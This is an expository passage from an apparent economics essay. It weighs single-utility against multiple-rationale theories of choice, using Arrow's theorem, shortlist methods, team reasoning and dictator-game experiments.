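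The theorem does not imply that a person with several criteria must have circular preferences. Her criteria may agree often enough for majority voting to work, and she only needs a method for the options she faces. Letting one criterion settle her choices is also much less troubling than letting one citizen decide for everyone, because criteria don't have a right to a say as citizens do.

Above all, Arrow's voters supply only rankings. A student who thinks that B's poverty matters more than B's looks is comparing the sizes of differences on two criteria. If she can do this in general, she can add up weighted scores to get a utility function. Sen showed in 1970 that measuring each voter's preferences on a numerical scale avoids Arrow's result only if the scales are comparable with each other.

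This is a problem for Etzioni. If pleasure and morality have no common scale, a person can't combine them into a complete and transitive ranking for every case she might face and still meet Arrow's other conditions. Etzioni must either allow some comparison between the two or accept that one always wins, that the ranking of two options can depend on a third, or that some rankings are incomplete or circular. Defenders of a single function avoid this problem because they already believe that people make such comparisons.

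### How many parts a person has

These theories don't determine how many parts a person has. Shefrin and Thaler give her one doer per period, but a period could be an hour or a month. In the example with the $500, the conflict disappears if a single doer lasts for both weeks. Fudenberg and Levine propose two kinds of self, and cite brain scans suggesting that impulsive and planned behaviour involve different areas. The scans give some support for two systems, but they don't show each system's payoffs or how much self-control reduces utility.

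If we can add as many parts as we like, a committee can explain anything. *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953) proves that majority voting among people with transitive preferences can produce any pattern of preferences whatsoever. It is easy to see how. Suppose we want the committee to prefer x to y without affecting its other choices. We add two members:

1. One ranks x first, y second, and then all the other options in some order.
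2. The other ranks all the other options first, in the reverse order, then x, then y.

The two members agree that x is better than y and cancel each other out on every other pair. We can reproduce any set of pairwise choices by adding two such members for each preference. Six members are enough for the professor who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

A single utility function at least rules out her cycle. Critics like Hodgson complain that utility theory can fit any behaviour, but a theory that allows any number of decision-makers within one person can fit even more. To make predictions, such a theory needs evidence about the decision-makers that doesn't come from the choices it is trying to explain. May's experiment provided some, because he described every candidate by the same three criteria. Anyone who assumed that students gave each criterion one vote could predict the direction of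 the cycle before any student answered.

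## Different rules of behaviour for different situations

A person might also have several behavioural functions and switch between them when her situation changes. Because she acts on only one ordering at a time, she doesn't need to combine them through anything like voting or bargaining. But unless a theory of this kind explains how the function is selected, it can fit any behaviour, just as a model of her as a committee can if the committee is large enough.

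### How many orderings fit a person's choices

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, discuss a diner who orders chicken when a restaurant offers only steak and chicken, but switches to steak when it also offers frog's legs, which he never orders. No single preference ordering fits both choices, so fitting them takes two orderings, one for restaurants with frog's legs and one for restaurants without them. The diner also has a sensible reason to switch, since a cook who can prepare frog's legs can probably prepare a good steak.

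In their terms, a set of orderings rationalises a person's choices if, on every menu, at least one of the orderings puts the option she takes at the top. They prove that n − 1 orderings are always enough for n options, whatever she does:

1. Pick an option b that she doesn't take from the full menu.
2. For every other option, write an ordering that puts that option first and b second. This gives n − 1 orderings.
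3. If she takes something other than b from a menu, the ordering that puts it first explains her choice.
4. If she takes b, the menu can't be the full one, so some option is missing. The ordering that puts the missing option first has b second, so b is the best of what remains.

Suppose the professor, who preferred contract A to B, B to C and C to A, picks A when the dean offers all three. With B as the option b, the two orderings are A-B-C and C-B-A. A-B-C explains why she picks A over B, B over C, and A from all three, and C-B-A explains why she picks C over A.

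An unrestricted set of orderings is therefore consistent with any record of choices. It also predicts almost nothing about a new menu, because every option except b comes first in one of the orderings.

Kalai and colleagues suggest looking for the smallest number of orderings that fits a person's choices, and taking the explanation less seriously as that number grows. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) questions whether this count distinguishes well between patterns of choice, because the share of possible patterns that need all n − 1 orderings approaches 100% as the number of options, n, grows. But this result seems a good reason to take low counts seriously. If almost every pattern over a long list of options needs the maximum number of orderings, someone whose choices need only two is very unlikely to be choosing at random.

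Even when a few orderings explain a person's choices, they may not reveal her reasons. The polite cake eater, who always takes the second-largest slice, needs only two orderings for four slices. From best to worst, one pair that works is (large, huge, small, medium) and (medium, small, huge, large). Neither ordering has anything to do with manners. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and say that if we know she cares about looking greedy, we should include that concern in the description of the slices instead.

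Theories that combine several utility functions in every choice have a similar problem. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* shows that, under one further assumption, such a theory typically needs at most five functions for each inconsistency in a person's choices. If the number of functions is unlimited, the theory can therefore explain any number of inconsistencies.

### Criteria in a fixed order

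One way to restrict the selector is to require a person to use the same criteria in the same order on every menu. In the simplest version, a first criterion removes some of the options and a second picks from the rest. Manzini and Mariotti call this a rational shortlist method in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*.

Suppose Bonnie gets 10 points of welfare from going out, 7 from sending her sister to babysit and 5 from doing it herself. She first rules out any action that would leave her more than 4 points worse off than another available action. She then chooses the most moral of the remaining actions.

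| Menu | Shortlist | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| **Babysit, send sister** | Both | Babysits |
| **Send sister, go out** | Both | Sends her sister |
| **Babysit, go out** | Go out | Goes out |
| **All three** | Send sister, go out | Sends her sister |

Her choices in the first three rows form the same cycle as under her earlier four-point rule, so no utility function over the three actions fits them. But under the earlier rule she went out when all three were available, because babysitting was too great a sacrifice and she then gave up on morality altogether. With the shortlist, she gives up only on babysitting.

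Manzini and Mariotti prove that a shortlist can produce someone's choices exactly when they satisfy two conditions:

- Expansion: if she takes x from each of two menus, she also takes it from the two menus combined.
- Weak WARP, a relaxed version of the weak axiom of revealed preference: if she takes x when only x and y are available, and again from a large menu that includes y, then she never takes y from a menu in between.

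The cake eater breaks Expansion. She takes the small slice from a plate of small and medium, and also from a plate of small and large, but takes the medium slice from a plate of all three. Adding more criteria doesn't help, because an option that wins every pairwise comparison survives any fixed list of criteria. Evidence can refute this theory, which is a virtue, but the theory fails for one of the best-known examples of a social norm. It fails because each criterion compares only two slices at a time, and whether a slice is the largest depends on the whole plate.

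Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, tested shortlists on data from two online experiments with members of a social network for knitters. In one, 277 people chose among four knitted dresses, from all 11 possible menus. In the other, 336 people chose among five ponchos, from 16 menus. A single ordering perfectly fitted 70.4% of people in the dress experiment and 50.3% in the poncho experiment. A shortlist fitted only four of the remaining 82 people in the first and 16 of the remaining 167 in the second. This was still better than chance, since a shortlist fitted about 1.2% of simulated people who chose at random from the dress menus and 0.3% of those who did so from the poncho menus.

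A rival theory, in which people maximise one ordering but overlook some of the options, fitted 75 of the 82 in the dress experiment and all of the 167 in the poncho experiment. The dress result supports the theory, since it fitted only 37% of the random choosers there. But it fitted every random chooser in the poncho experiment, so that result is not evidence for it. Choosing a poncho also involves little conflict between duty and pleasure, and people might use shortlists more often when the two conflict.

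Even when a model fits a person's choices well, the criteria behind those choices remain uncertain. Akgün and Gerasimou find 12 different pairs of criteria that produce the same cycle over three options. An economist would need other evidence to tell which pair the person used.

### A rule for who decides

Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026), in *Choice via Dual Ownership*, allow exactly two orderings and use an "ownership rule" to select which one applies to each menu. For example, a parent might let a child decide when there are few options and take over when there are many. Under such a rule, control can switch only once as a menu grows.

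A record of choices can show that two orderings are not enough to explain an agent's behaviour. Suppose a diner chooses soup from a menu of soup, salad and pasta. He chooses salad when the restaurant adds steak, and pasta when it adds frog's legs as well. Pasta is on all three menus, so any ordering that ranks it first on the longest menu also ranks it first on the other two, where he chose something else. Similarly, any ordering that ranks salad first on the second menu also ranks it first on the shortest, where he chose soup. He therefore needs three orderings, one for each menu.

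Their most interesting selector looks at both orderings before deciding. It compares the favourites of the two orderings, and gives control to the ordering whose favourite ranks higher on the other one. If Bonnie feels sympathy for the parents, her orderings are:

- Morality: babysit, send her sister, go out.
- Welfare: send her sister, go out, babysit.

Babysitting ranks first for Bonnie by morality but last by welfare, while sending her sister ranks first by welfare and second by morality. Bonnie therefore follows the welfare ranking and sends her sister. This rule does not need the exchange rate between pleasure and duty that Etzioni's theory required but lacked.

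Oddly, though, adding an option that Bonnie would never take can change what the rule requires. If her sister is busy, the best option on each ordering is the worst on the other, so the rule allows Bonnie either to babysit or to go out. Suppose she could also go out and lie to the parents about it, which is worse than going out honestly on both orderings but still better for her welfare than babysitting. Going out honestly is then no longer last for morality, while babysitting is still last for welfare, so the rule requires her to go out. Marketing researchers have found that people do respond to decoys of this kind, but a decoy seems a poor reason to let the parents down.

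### Asking what "we" should do

All the rules so far start from how Bonnie ranks her own actions. In team reasoning, which the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed from the 1990s, a person starts from what would be best for a group. *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* (Gold, 2014) describes the basic version, in which a member looks for the combination of everyone's actions that best promotes the group's objective and then does her part in it. Rose reasoned this way about the caps when she thought of herself as one of a pair. The pair's total gain is 6 if both give, 4 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so her part was to give.

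A strong enough concern for Bill would lead to the same choice there, but a game called Hi-Lo separates the two motives. Suppose Rose and Bill have agreed to meet but forgot to say at which of two cafés. Meeting at the better one is worth 2 to each, meeting at the worse one is worth 1, and missing each other is worth nothing. Rose should go to whichever café she expects Bill to choose. Bill is in the same position, so neither has anything to base an expectation on.

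Caring about Bill doesn't help Rose choose. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, point out that the two players always gain the same amount in this game, so any weighted average of their gains equals Rose's own gain. If she asks what the two of them should do, the answer is obviously the better option, and nearly everyone in experiments picks it.

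These experiments are weaker evidence for team reasoning than they look. If Rose thinks Bill is equally likely to go to either café, she expects to gain 1 at the better café and 0.5 at the worse one. Gold and Colman call this argument a fallacy, because a rational Bill would reason the same way and go to the better café for certain, contradicting her assumption. Their objection is correct for perfectly rational players who know that they are both rational. But ordinary people may well use the fallacious argument, which leads them to the better café, as team reasoning does.

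Team reasoning makes a bigger difference when cooperating is risky. In Robert Aumann's version of the stag hunt, two hunters get 9 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 8 if the other hunts the stag and 7 if the other also hunts hares, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. A hunter who thinks only of what she herself should do will hunt the stag only if she is more than 7/8 sure that the other will. Two hunters who reason as a team, and know this about each other, will hunt the stag.

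What triggers team reasoning is less clear. Bacharach thought a person must first see the situation in terms of "we", and that games in which both players could do better together tend to prompt this. But Gold reports that Bacharach also thought a player might see the prisoner's dilemma mainly as a chance for the other to double-cross her. The theory then predicts that some people will cooperate and others won't, so an economist needs to know how each of them sees the game.

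Bacharach and Sugden also disagree about what a team reasoner should do when she isn't sure that her partner is one too. Suppose Rose thinks there is a probability q that Bill is team reasoning, and that he will otherwise keep his cap. The pair's expected gain is 4 + 2q if she gives and 2 + 2q if she doesn't. On Bacharach's approach, with the pair's total gain as the objective, she gives even if q is 0 and Bill is certain to exploit her. Sugden requires some assurance that others will do their part, so on his approach she would keep her cap in that case.

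The group's objective needs some restriction too. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) objects that a suitable team utility function can justify any outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. If the function counted only Rose's gain, the best outcome would be for Bill to give his cap and Rose to keep hers. Gold avoids this by assuming that the function treats the players symmetrically and rises with each player's gain.

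### Asking what everyone should do

The economist John Roemer proposed a different question. In what he calls Kantian optimisation, a person chooses the action that she would most like everyone to choose. Suppose Rose and Bill each give their cap away with the same probability p. Rose's expected gain is then

3p² + 0 × p(1 − p) + 4(1 − p)p + 1 × (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p

This is highest at p = 1, so she gives. If she instead took Bill's probability p as fixed and chose only her own probability r, her expected gain would be 1 + 3p − r, which is highest at r = 0, so she would keep her cap. The two calculations use the same payoffs but compare different alternatives.

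Roemer's rule doesn't always require full cooperation. In Hammond's voting example, the average gain is highest when three quarters of people vote, so a Kantian voter votes with probability 3/4.

An older argument for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rests on the claim that rational players in identical positions must act identically. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) traces the argument to Anatol Rapoport and reports Ken Binmore's objection that it simply rules out the outcomes in which the players act differently. Roemer's rule does not require this claim. Rose can follow the rule knowing that Bill might keep his cap and leave her with nothing. Roemer therefore expects people to follow it mainly where they trust one another.

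The rule also works badly when people need to do different things. Suppose a phone call drops, and Rose and Bill each gain 4 if exactly one of them calls back, but nothing otherwise. If each calls back with probability p, each expects to gain 8p(1 − p), which is at most 2. A team could do better by having Rose call while Bill waits, provided something singles out that plan, such as a custom that the original caller rings back.

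Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull include part of Roemer's question in a single utility function. An agent they call *homo moralis* puts weight 1 − k on her actual gain and weight k on what she would gain if everyone acted as she does. Suppose Rose is such an agent. If Bill gives his cap, she gets a utility of 3 from giving and 4(1 − k) + k = 4 − 3k from keeping. If he keeps it, she gets 3k from giving and 1 from keeping. Either way, she gives when k is above 1/3.

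Rose's affection for Bill also had to be above 1/3, so the caps can't distinguish the two motives either, but the cafés can. If Bill is going to the worse café, Rose gets 2k from the better one and 1 from the worse one. If k is above 1/2, she therefore goes to the better café whatever she expects Bill to do.

| | Caps | Cafés |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-interest** | Keeps | Goes where she expects Bill |
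| **Sympathy (a = 1)** | Gives | Goes where she expects Bill |
| **Team reasoning** | Gives | Goes to the better café |
| **Roemer's rule** | Gives | Goes to the better café |
| ***Homo moralis*, k = 0.4** | Gives | Goes where she expects Bill |
| ***Homo moralis*, k = 0.6** | Gives | Goes to the better café |

Gold and Colman are right that no reweighting of the two players' gains solves Hi-Lo, but a single utility function can solve it if it also depends on what would happen if everyone did the same.

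There is an evolutionary argument for this function. *The evolution of utility functions and psychological altruism* (Clavien and Chapuisat, 2016) reports Alger and Weibull's finding that purely selfish and purely altruistic functions are less stable than one of this kind. The example of the caps shows roughly why. Suppose a few people who always give appear in a population that always keeps, and each giver has a probability r of meeting another giver. Givers gain 3r on average and keepers gain about 1, so giving spreads if r is above 1/3. This is the same threshold as for k, and in Alger and Weibull's model the stable value of k equals the tendency of similar people to meet. The result assumes that people can't observe one another's preferences. It is a reason to look for people with this function in experiments, but it doesn't show that they exist.

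### Duties that come before payoffs

The philosopher Joseph Heath argues that norms apply to actions directly, regardless of their outcomes. In his account of deontic constraints, a person judges an action partly by its expected outcomes and partly by how well it fits the norms she accepts. Suppose Rose has agreed to swap, and a norm of honouring agreements adds w to the value of giving. Giving leaves her 1 worse off whatever Bill does, so she gives if w is above 1. Heath's norms are not desires, but assigning them a numerical weight produces a single function over Rose's actions.

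Under Minkler's rule, a person fulfils any relevant commitment before she maximises her utility. Minkler admits that some people may turn to duty only after satisfying their preferences.

Changing the cost of a duty can distinguish these two accounts. When Bonnie weighed her promise against money, she was willing to pay a taxi fare of up to $58 to keep it. Under Minkler's rule, she would pay any fare she could afford. Few people would give up a month's wages to help a friend carry boxes, so the rule seems plausible only if commitments have exceptions, which the theory would then have to specify.

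Like Sen, Minkler thinks commitment matters for public goods and at work. Some listeners may pay for public radio because they feel committed to paying for what they use. If some people keep their word even without an incentive to, firms may also need fewer of the contracts and incentives that economists have designed to stop employees shirking and business partners cheating.

### Frames and heuristics

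Unlike promises, many possible triggers are hard to observe. The sociologist Siegwart Lindenberg and the psychologist Linda Steg proposed in 2007 that one of three goals usually dominates how a person sees a situation: to feel better now (a hedonic goal), to protect or increase her resources (a gain goal), or to act appropriately (a normative goal). The dominant goal, or "goal frame", affects which options she notices and which features of them she cares about. The other two goals can still strengthen or weaken it.

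In their theory, the normative goal depends most on support from the surroundings. Rose might see swapping caps at a friend's house as a matter of behaving well, but the same swap at a market stall as a matter of getting a good deal. The theory predicts that she will cooperate less if she sees others ignoring norms, even if her payoffs stay the same.

Having different rules for different situations can also explain why some payments backfire. Alkire and Deneulin, in *Individual motivation, its nature, determinants and consequences for within group behavior*, argue that policies designed for self-interested people can undermine their other motives. Suppose a town starts paying residents $5 an hour to clear snow that they used to clear out of duty. If money and duty simply add up in a resident's utility function, the pay should never make her less willing to do the work. But if the pay makes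 her see the work as a job, she may decide that $5 an hour is too little. An economist could represent this with a utility function in which pay reduces the value of duty, but would have to know about the effect to include it.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes a person as having a toolbox of heuristics, simple rules that each work well in certain environments. Many of them are for making judgements. When deciding which of two cities is larger, someone who recognises only one of them can guess that one. If she recognises both, she can go through the clues she knows, most reliable first, until one favours a city, and choose that city. Which heuristic she can use depends on what she remembers.

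This theory makes the surprising prediction that knowing less can sometimes help. Suppose someone has to pick the larger city in each pair drawn from ten cities, and she recognises five of them. In 25 of the 45 possible pairs she recognises exactly one city, and choosing it is right 80% of the time. In ten pairs she recognises both, and her other knowledge leads her to the right answer 60% of the time. In the remaining ten she recognises neither and has to guess. On average, she gets about 69% right. Someone who recognised all ten cities, with the same other knowledge, would get only 60%.

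Following a single heuristic may still amount to maximising a function. For example, checking three yes-or-no clues in order leads to the same choices as scoring them 4, 2 and 1 and picking the option with the highest total. But the elimination heuristics that Gigerenzer and his colleague Peter Todd describe, which Manzini and Mariotti say their shortlists formalise, can produce cycles of choice that no function fits. If psychologists can add a new heuristic after every surprising choice, the toolbox rules out no behaviour, just as Kalai and colleagues' unrestricted set of orderings rules out none.

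### Whether the selector is a utility function in disguise

A single ordering can sometimes represent an agent who seems to follow different rules in different situations. Suppose Bonnie babysits if she can and otherwise pleases herself. She seems to switch from a moral ordering to a selfish one, but the single ordering "babysit, go out, send her sister" gives the same choices from every set of options.

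Now suppose she does the most moral thing available as long as it leaves her with more than 6 points of welfare, and otherwise pleases herself. Going out is again worth 10 points, sending her sister is worth 7 and babysitting is worth 5. If she can only send her sister or go out, she sends her sister. If she can also babysit, the most moral option would leave her with only 5 points, so she goes out. No single ordering of the options fits both choices. Kalai and colleagues prove that one ordering always fits a person's choices if, as in the first case, she drops morality only when no available option is moral enough. A single ordering typically doesn't fit when she drops morality because the moral option would leave her with too little welfare.

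When the trigger lies outside the menu, a defender of the single function can include it in the function. Clavien and Chapuisat in fact describe utility functions as general instructions for deciding which behavioural strategy to use. One of their examples, from the economist David Levine, has Rose put this weight on Bill's gain:

(a + λb) / (1 + λ)

Here a is Rose's own altruism, b is how altruistic she believes Bill to be, and λ is how much his altruism matters to her. If a is 0.5 and λ is 1, the weight is 0.5 when she believes Bill is as altruistic as she is, and 0.25 when she believes he is selfish. She needs a weight above 1/3 to give him her cap, so she gives it in the first case but not the second. A single function therefore produces what looks like one rule for kind people and another for selfish ones.

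Unlike the two rules, this function also predicts what Rose will do with someone in between. She gives if she believes b is above about 0.17. But a function that sets her k to 0.6 at a friend's house and 0 at a market is only a list of rules in different notation. It makes the same predictions as goal frames, and using it requires the same evidence about which places prompt which frame.

The selector might also maximise something itself. Suppose Bonnie compares two policies for the coming year. If she keeps every promise, she gains 100 points from other people's trust and loses 60 through inconvenience. If she breaks the awkward ones, she gains 50 and loses 20. She adopts the strict policy, which leaves her 10 points better off. One evening she could gain 5 points by breaking a promise without anyone finding out, but she keeps it. A utility function over policies represents her choice of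 policy, but her welfare that evening doesn't explain why she kept the promise. She would do better still with a policy of breaking promises only when nobody would find out, provided she could reliably tell when that was.

If a person has to choose the selector that determines which rule she follows, she needs another rule for choosing it, which leads to the same regress as ranking her meta-rankings. The regress stops if the selector operates without her choosing it, as when a market prompts a frame or she follows a learned habit. The psychologists Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed such a selector for heuristics in 2006. Each heuristic has a strength that grows when using it is rewarded, and a person uses heuristics in proportion to their strengths. If two heuristics have strengths of 30 and 10, she uses the stronger one about 75% of the time, whereas someone who maximised over heuristics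 would always use it. An experimenter can test this by changing which heuristic is rewarded and observing how quickly people switch.

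## What experiments show about one function or many

Many experiments on unselfish behaviour use the dictator game. A volunteer gets a sum such as $10 and may give any part of it to a stranger, who cannot influence the decision. *Taking games* (Flage, 2024) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which 64% of dictators gave something and the average gift was 28% of the money. These gifts refute the theory that everyone maximises her own earnings, but not the single-utility view. If Rose keeps $7 and gives $3, a utility function that also counts the stranger's money can rank that split highest.

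An experimenter can show that no function of the two people's earnings fits Rose only if her choices conflict with one another, as the circular choices of some of May's students did. In *Moral Costs and Rational Choice*, Cox, List and colleagues (2024) sort dictator experiments by this standard and conclude that only a small part of the research conflicts with every complete and transitive ordering of the two payoffs. Even in those cases, a defender of a single function can add something to it, such as who owned the money first, and the addition is worth having if it predicts new choices.

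### Giving at different prices

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether people give consistently when the cost of giving changes. They had 176 economics students make eight or eleven decisions each about how to divide tokens with an anonymous partner. In one decision, a token might be worth 30 cents to the student and 10 cents to her partner, and in another the reverse. Across decisions, giving a partner $1 cost the student between 25 cents and $4. One decision, picked at random, counted for real money.

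GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, extends the weak axiom to chains of choices. Suppose a student has 40 tokens, each worth 30 cents to her or 10 cents to her partner. She keeps five and passes 35, so she gets $1.50 and her partner gets $3.50. When the values are reversed, she keeps 35 and passes five, so she gets $3.50 and her partner $1.50.

No utility function that rises with both people's money can represent these choices. In the first decision she could have had $7.50 for herself and $1.50 for her partner, which is better for her than her second split and no worse for her partner. In the second she could have had $2.50 for herself and $4.50 for her partner, which is better for both than her first split. Each split would therefore have to rank above the other.

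Only 18 of the 176 students broke any of the axioms, and only three did so by more than a small margin. The test was reasonably strict, since 78% of simulated people who chose at random in the eight-decision version broke the axioms.

The students' functions differed widely. Forty students always kept everything, as if maximising their own earnings. Another 25 always equalised the two amounts, as if maximising the smaller one, and 11 gave each token to the person for whom it was worth more, as if maximising the total. The other 57% fell in between.

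This is strong evidence for the representation claim, and the function needs only the student's money and her partner's as inputs. It is much weaker evidence for the explanation claim, because the 25 students who always equalised may have followed the rule "split it evenly", which gives the same choices as the utility function at every price. Andreoni and Miller also varied little besides the budgets, and they expected that theories might need to include other features of the situation.

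They found one such complication themselves. They gave 34 of the students fixed divisions of tokens and let them choose how much each token was worth, from nothing to 10 cents. Choosing less than 10 cents left both the student and their partner with less money. Eight students still did so, mostly when their partner had far more tokens. A well-behaved function that counts a richer partner's money as a bad thing could fit all the choices of only four of the eight.

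### Adding an option to take

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, changed the menu instead of the price. At the University of Maryland, both players got $5 and the dictator got another $5, which she could share. In one version she could also take $1 from her partner, and in another she could take up to $5. Drouvelis (2023), in *Dictator giving and taking*, repeated the experiment with 165 dictators in Botswana, using 10 pula in place of each $5. The table gives the share of dictators who gave something:

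| | Maryland | Botswana |
|---|---|---|
| **Can only give** | 71% | 92% |
| **Can also take one unit** | 35% | 64% |
| **Can also take the full amount** | 10% | 64% |

Most economic models of generosity assume convex preferences, which roughly means that people prefer a mixture to the extremes. If Rose would rather give $1 than nothing, convexity implies that she would also rather give nothing than take $1. The option to take should then make no difference to her, so List's results count against these models.

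As Cox and colleagues point out, a single ordering doesn't have to be convex. Rose might prefer taking $1 to giving $2.50, and giving $2.50 to giving nothing. She would then give $2.50 when she can't take and take $1 when she can. This ranking is odd but complete and transitive.

But Rose would break Chernoff's condition, as the cake eater did, if she gave $1 when she couldn't take and neither gave nor took when she could. List placed each dictator in only one version, so he could not observe anyone doing this. But Drouvelis assigned people to versions at random, so the shares making each choice can be compared across versions. With a single ordering of payoffs, anyone who neither gives nor takes when taking is allowed would also give nothing when it isn't, unless she is indifferent. Zero transfers should therefore be at least as common in the version without taking. In Botswana they were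 much rarer, at 8% compared with about 27% when dictators could take one pula. With 53 dictators in each version, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It seems to be better evidence against a stable ordering of payoffs than the fall in the number of givers.

Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, reanalysed the meta-analysis that Flage cites. They found it robust except for how it coded the option to take. Across the pooled experiments, that option reduces giving.

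List suggests that how wrong a selfish choice seems to people depends on their other options. Giving nothing is the most selfish choice when people can only give, but it looks fairly decent when they can also take. A single function can represent this if it includes how far a choice is from the most selfish one available.

The utility function also has to include where the money came from. In the last version of the experiment, 47 dictators and their partners first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour. The dictators could still take up to $5, but 66% neither gave nor took anything.

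### The same payoffs from a different starting point

Flage's meta-analysis covers 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions. Most of them compared a giving game, in which the dictator starts with the money and may give some to a partner, with a taking game, in which the partner starts with the money and the dictator may take some. The possible final splits are the same in both games, but dictators left their partners an average of 27.5% of the money in the giving game and 35.5% in the taking game. The effect was too small for many single experiments to detect. Sixteen papers reported no significant difference, while 14 found more generosity in the taking game and three found less.

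No function of the final payoffs alone can produce this difference. Flage describes two ways to add the starting point to the function. One is loss aversion, since giving away a dollar is a loss, while leaving a dollar untaken is only a missed gain. The other is that taking seems worse than not giving. An experiment by Oleg Korenok and colleagues gives some support to the second. Most dictators preferred a giving game to a taking game with the same possible payoffs, and they would give up part of their money to avoid taking. Loss aversion alone would give a dictator no obvious reason to pay to avoid a game in which she starts with nothing.

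Cox and colleagues combine the starting point and the menu in what they call a moral reference point. Let e be the two people's starting amounts. Let P be what each would get if the other received as much as the menu allows. The reference point is

r = λP + (1 − λ)e

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person puts on P. If r moves in the dictator's favour, she should keep at least as much as before. When r stays the same, her choices should satisfy Chernoff's condition as usual.

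They tested this with 306 dictators, who divided $30 with a partner. One set of games looked like this, with the dictator's amount first and λ set to ½ for illustration:

| | Start | P | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give up to $8** | 27, 3 | 19, 3 | 23, 3 |
| **Take up to $8** | 19, 11 | 19, 3 | 19, 7 |
| **Give or take up to $8** | 19, 11 | 11, 3 | 15, 7 |

The theory predicts that dictators keep the most in the first game and the least in the third, whatever λ is. Each dictator made decisions in two of the games. On average, dictators kept $23.43 in the game with the reference point that favoured them more and $22.47 in the other. In two similar sets of games, with budgets that favoured the partner more, the gaps were $0.64 and $0.23, and the second could easily be due to chance.

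The evidence for the theory is modest. The largest gap is about $1 in $30, and these averages leave out 18 dictators whose choices were hard to interpret. Averaged over all dictators, the amount kept was slightly higher in the taking game than in the giving game in two of the three sets, the opposite of the prediction. But the approach is a good model for defenders of a single function. An experimenter can measure the starting amounts and the menu's limits before anyone chooses, so the theory can be proved wrong, unlike one whose function depends on the whole menu in some unspecified way.

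### Paying to avoid the choice

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked 40 dictators how they would divide $10. Then, before the receivers had heard about the game, they offered each dictator $9 to leave it. If the dictator accepted, the receiver would get nothing and never learn that there had been money to share. Eleven dictators accepted, including nine who had planned to give something.

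A selfish dictator would do better to keep all $10 than to leave, and one who also cares about the receiver would do better to keep $9 and give $1. A utility function of the two payoffs could fit the decision to leave only if the extra dollar lowered utility no matter who got it.

A second experiment counts against even that strange function. Twenty-one dictators played the same game, and nine of them left. Another 24 played a private version, in which the receiver would get any gift as an unexplained addition to the pay for an earlier task. Only one of them left. The possible payoffs were the same, so the dictators who left the ordinary game seem to have cared about what the receiver would know. If they had left just because they disliked deciding, or thought the experimenters wanted them to leave, more dictators should have left the private game too.

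A single function can represent this if it includes beliefs. Dana and colleagues suggest

U = (10 − m) − a × |μ − m|

Here m is the gift, μ is the gift that the dictator thinks the receiver expects, and a is how much she minds giving more or less than μ. Suppose μ is $5. If she leaves, the receiver expects nothing and her utility is 9. If she stays and a is above 1, she gives $5 and her utility is 5, so she prefers to leave. If a is between 0.2 and 1, she would give nothing, but her utility would be 10 − 5a, which is below 9, so she also leaves. She stays only if a is below 0.2, and then she keeps everything.

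This function implies that nobody who gives $5 will stay, but across the two ordinary games, 26 of the 43 dictators who planned to give something did stay. Their function also needs a term for the receiver's money. If each dollar the receiver gets is worth b to the dictator, giving $5 yields 5 + 5b, which is better than leaving if b is above 0.8.

The economist Bart Wilson worries about adding terms like this. In a 2013 essay for Econlib, he mentions one experiment in which 67% of people chose $25 for themselves and $15 for someone else over $40 for themselves and nothing for the other person, and another in which 97% kept the whole $40. He says economists respond by adding a parameter for fairness or kindness, but have no evidence for the motive apart from the choice it is meant to explain. This complaint is fair for many such parameters but weaker for the belief term, because Dana and colleagues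 changed what receivers would know while keeping the money the same, and the dictators' behaviour changed as the term predicts.

### When a fine makes parents later

The day-care study by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, is a favourite example of a payment that crowds out duty. It took place in ten private centres in Haifa over 20 weeks in 1998. For four weeks they only counted the parents who collected their children late. Then six of the centres, selected at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for being ten or more minutes late. They cancelled it at the start of week 17. The average number of late pickups per centre each week was:

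| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Centres with the fine** | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| **Other centres** | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

If the fine had only made lateness more expensive, parents should have been late less often. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* describes the well-known explanation that the fine turned the teachers' extra time into something to buy and displaced the parents' social motives. On this account, the parents switched from one behavioural function to another, much as goal-framing theory would predict, and cancelling the fine did not switch them back.

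But Gneezy and Rustichini also offer a model in which parents are ordinary maximisers who learn something from the fine. The contract didn't say what would happen to parents who were late. Suppose that being late is worth 30 shekels to a father, but he fears a 1% chance each time that the centre will expel his child, and he would pay 5,000 shekels to avoid an expulsion. The expected cost of being late is 50 shekels, so he comes on time. When the centre announces a fine of 10 shekels, he infers that this is the worst that can happen, and starts coming late. Cancelling the fine doesn't bring back his fear. His utility function is the same throughout, and only his beliefs have changed.

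The counts fit both explanations. Researchers could separate them by promising all parents at the outset that no child will lose their place because of lateness. Parents would then learn little from a fine about the risk of expulsion, and if they still came later after it was introduced, a reduced fear of expulsion could not be the reason. Without a test of this kind, the study is a problem for simple theories of deterrence, but it doesn't show that parents lack a single utility function.

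### Rejecting money

In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer almost nothing.

Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran this game in 15 small-scale societies around 2000. Average offers ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% in the Indonesian whaling village of Lamalera. These results refute some economists' assumption that people everywhere are selfish, but people in different societies may simply have different utility functions.

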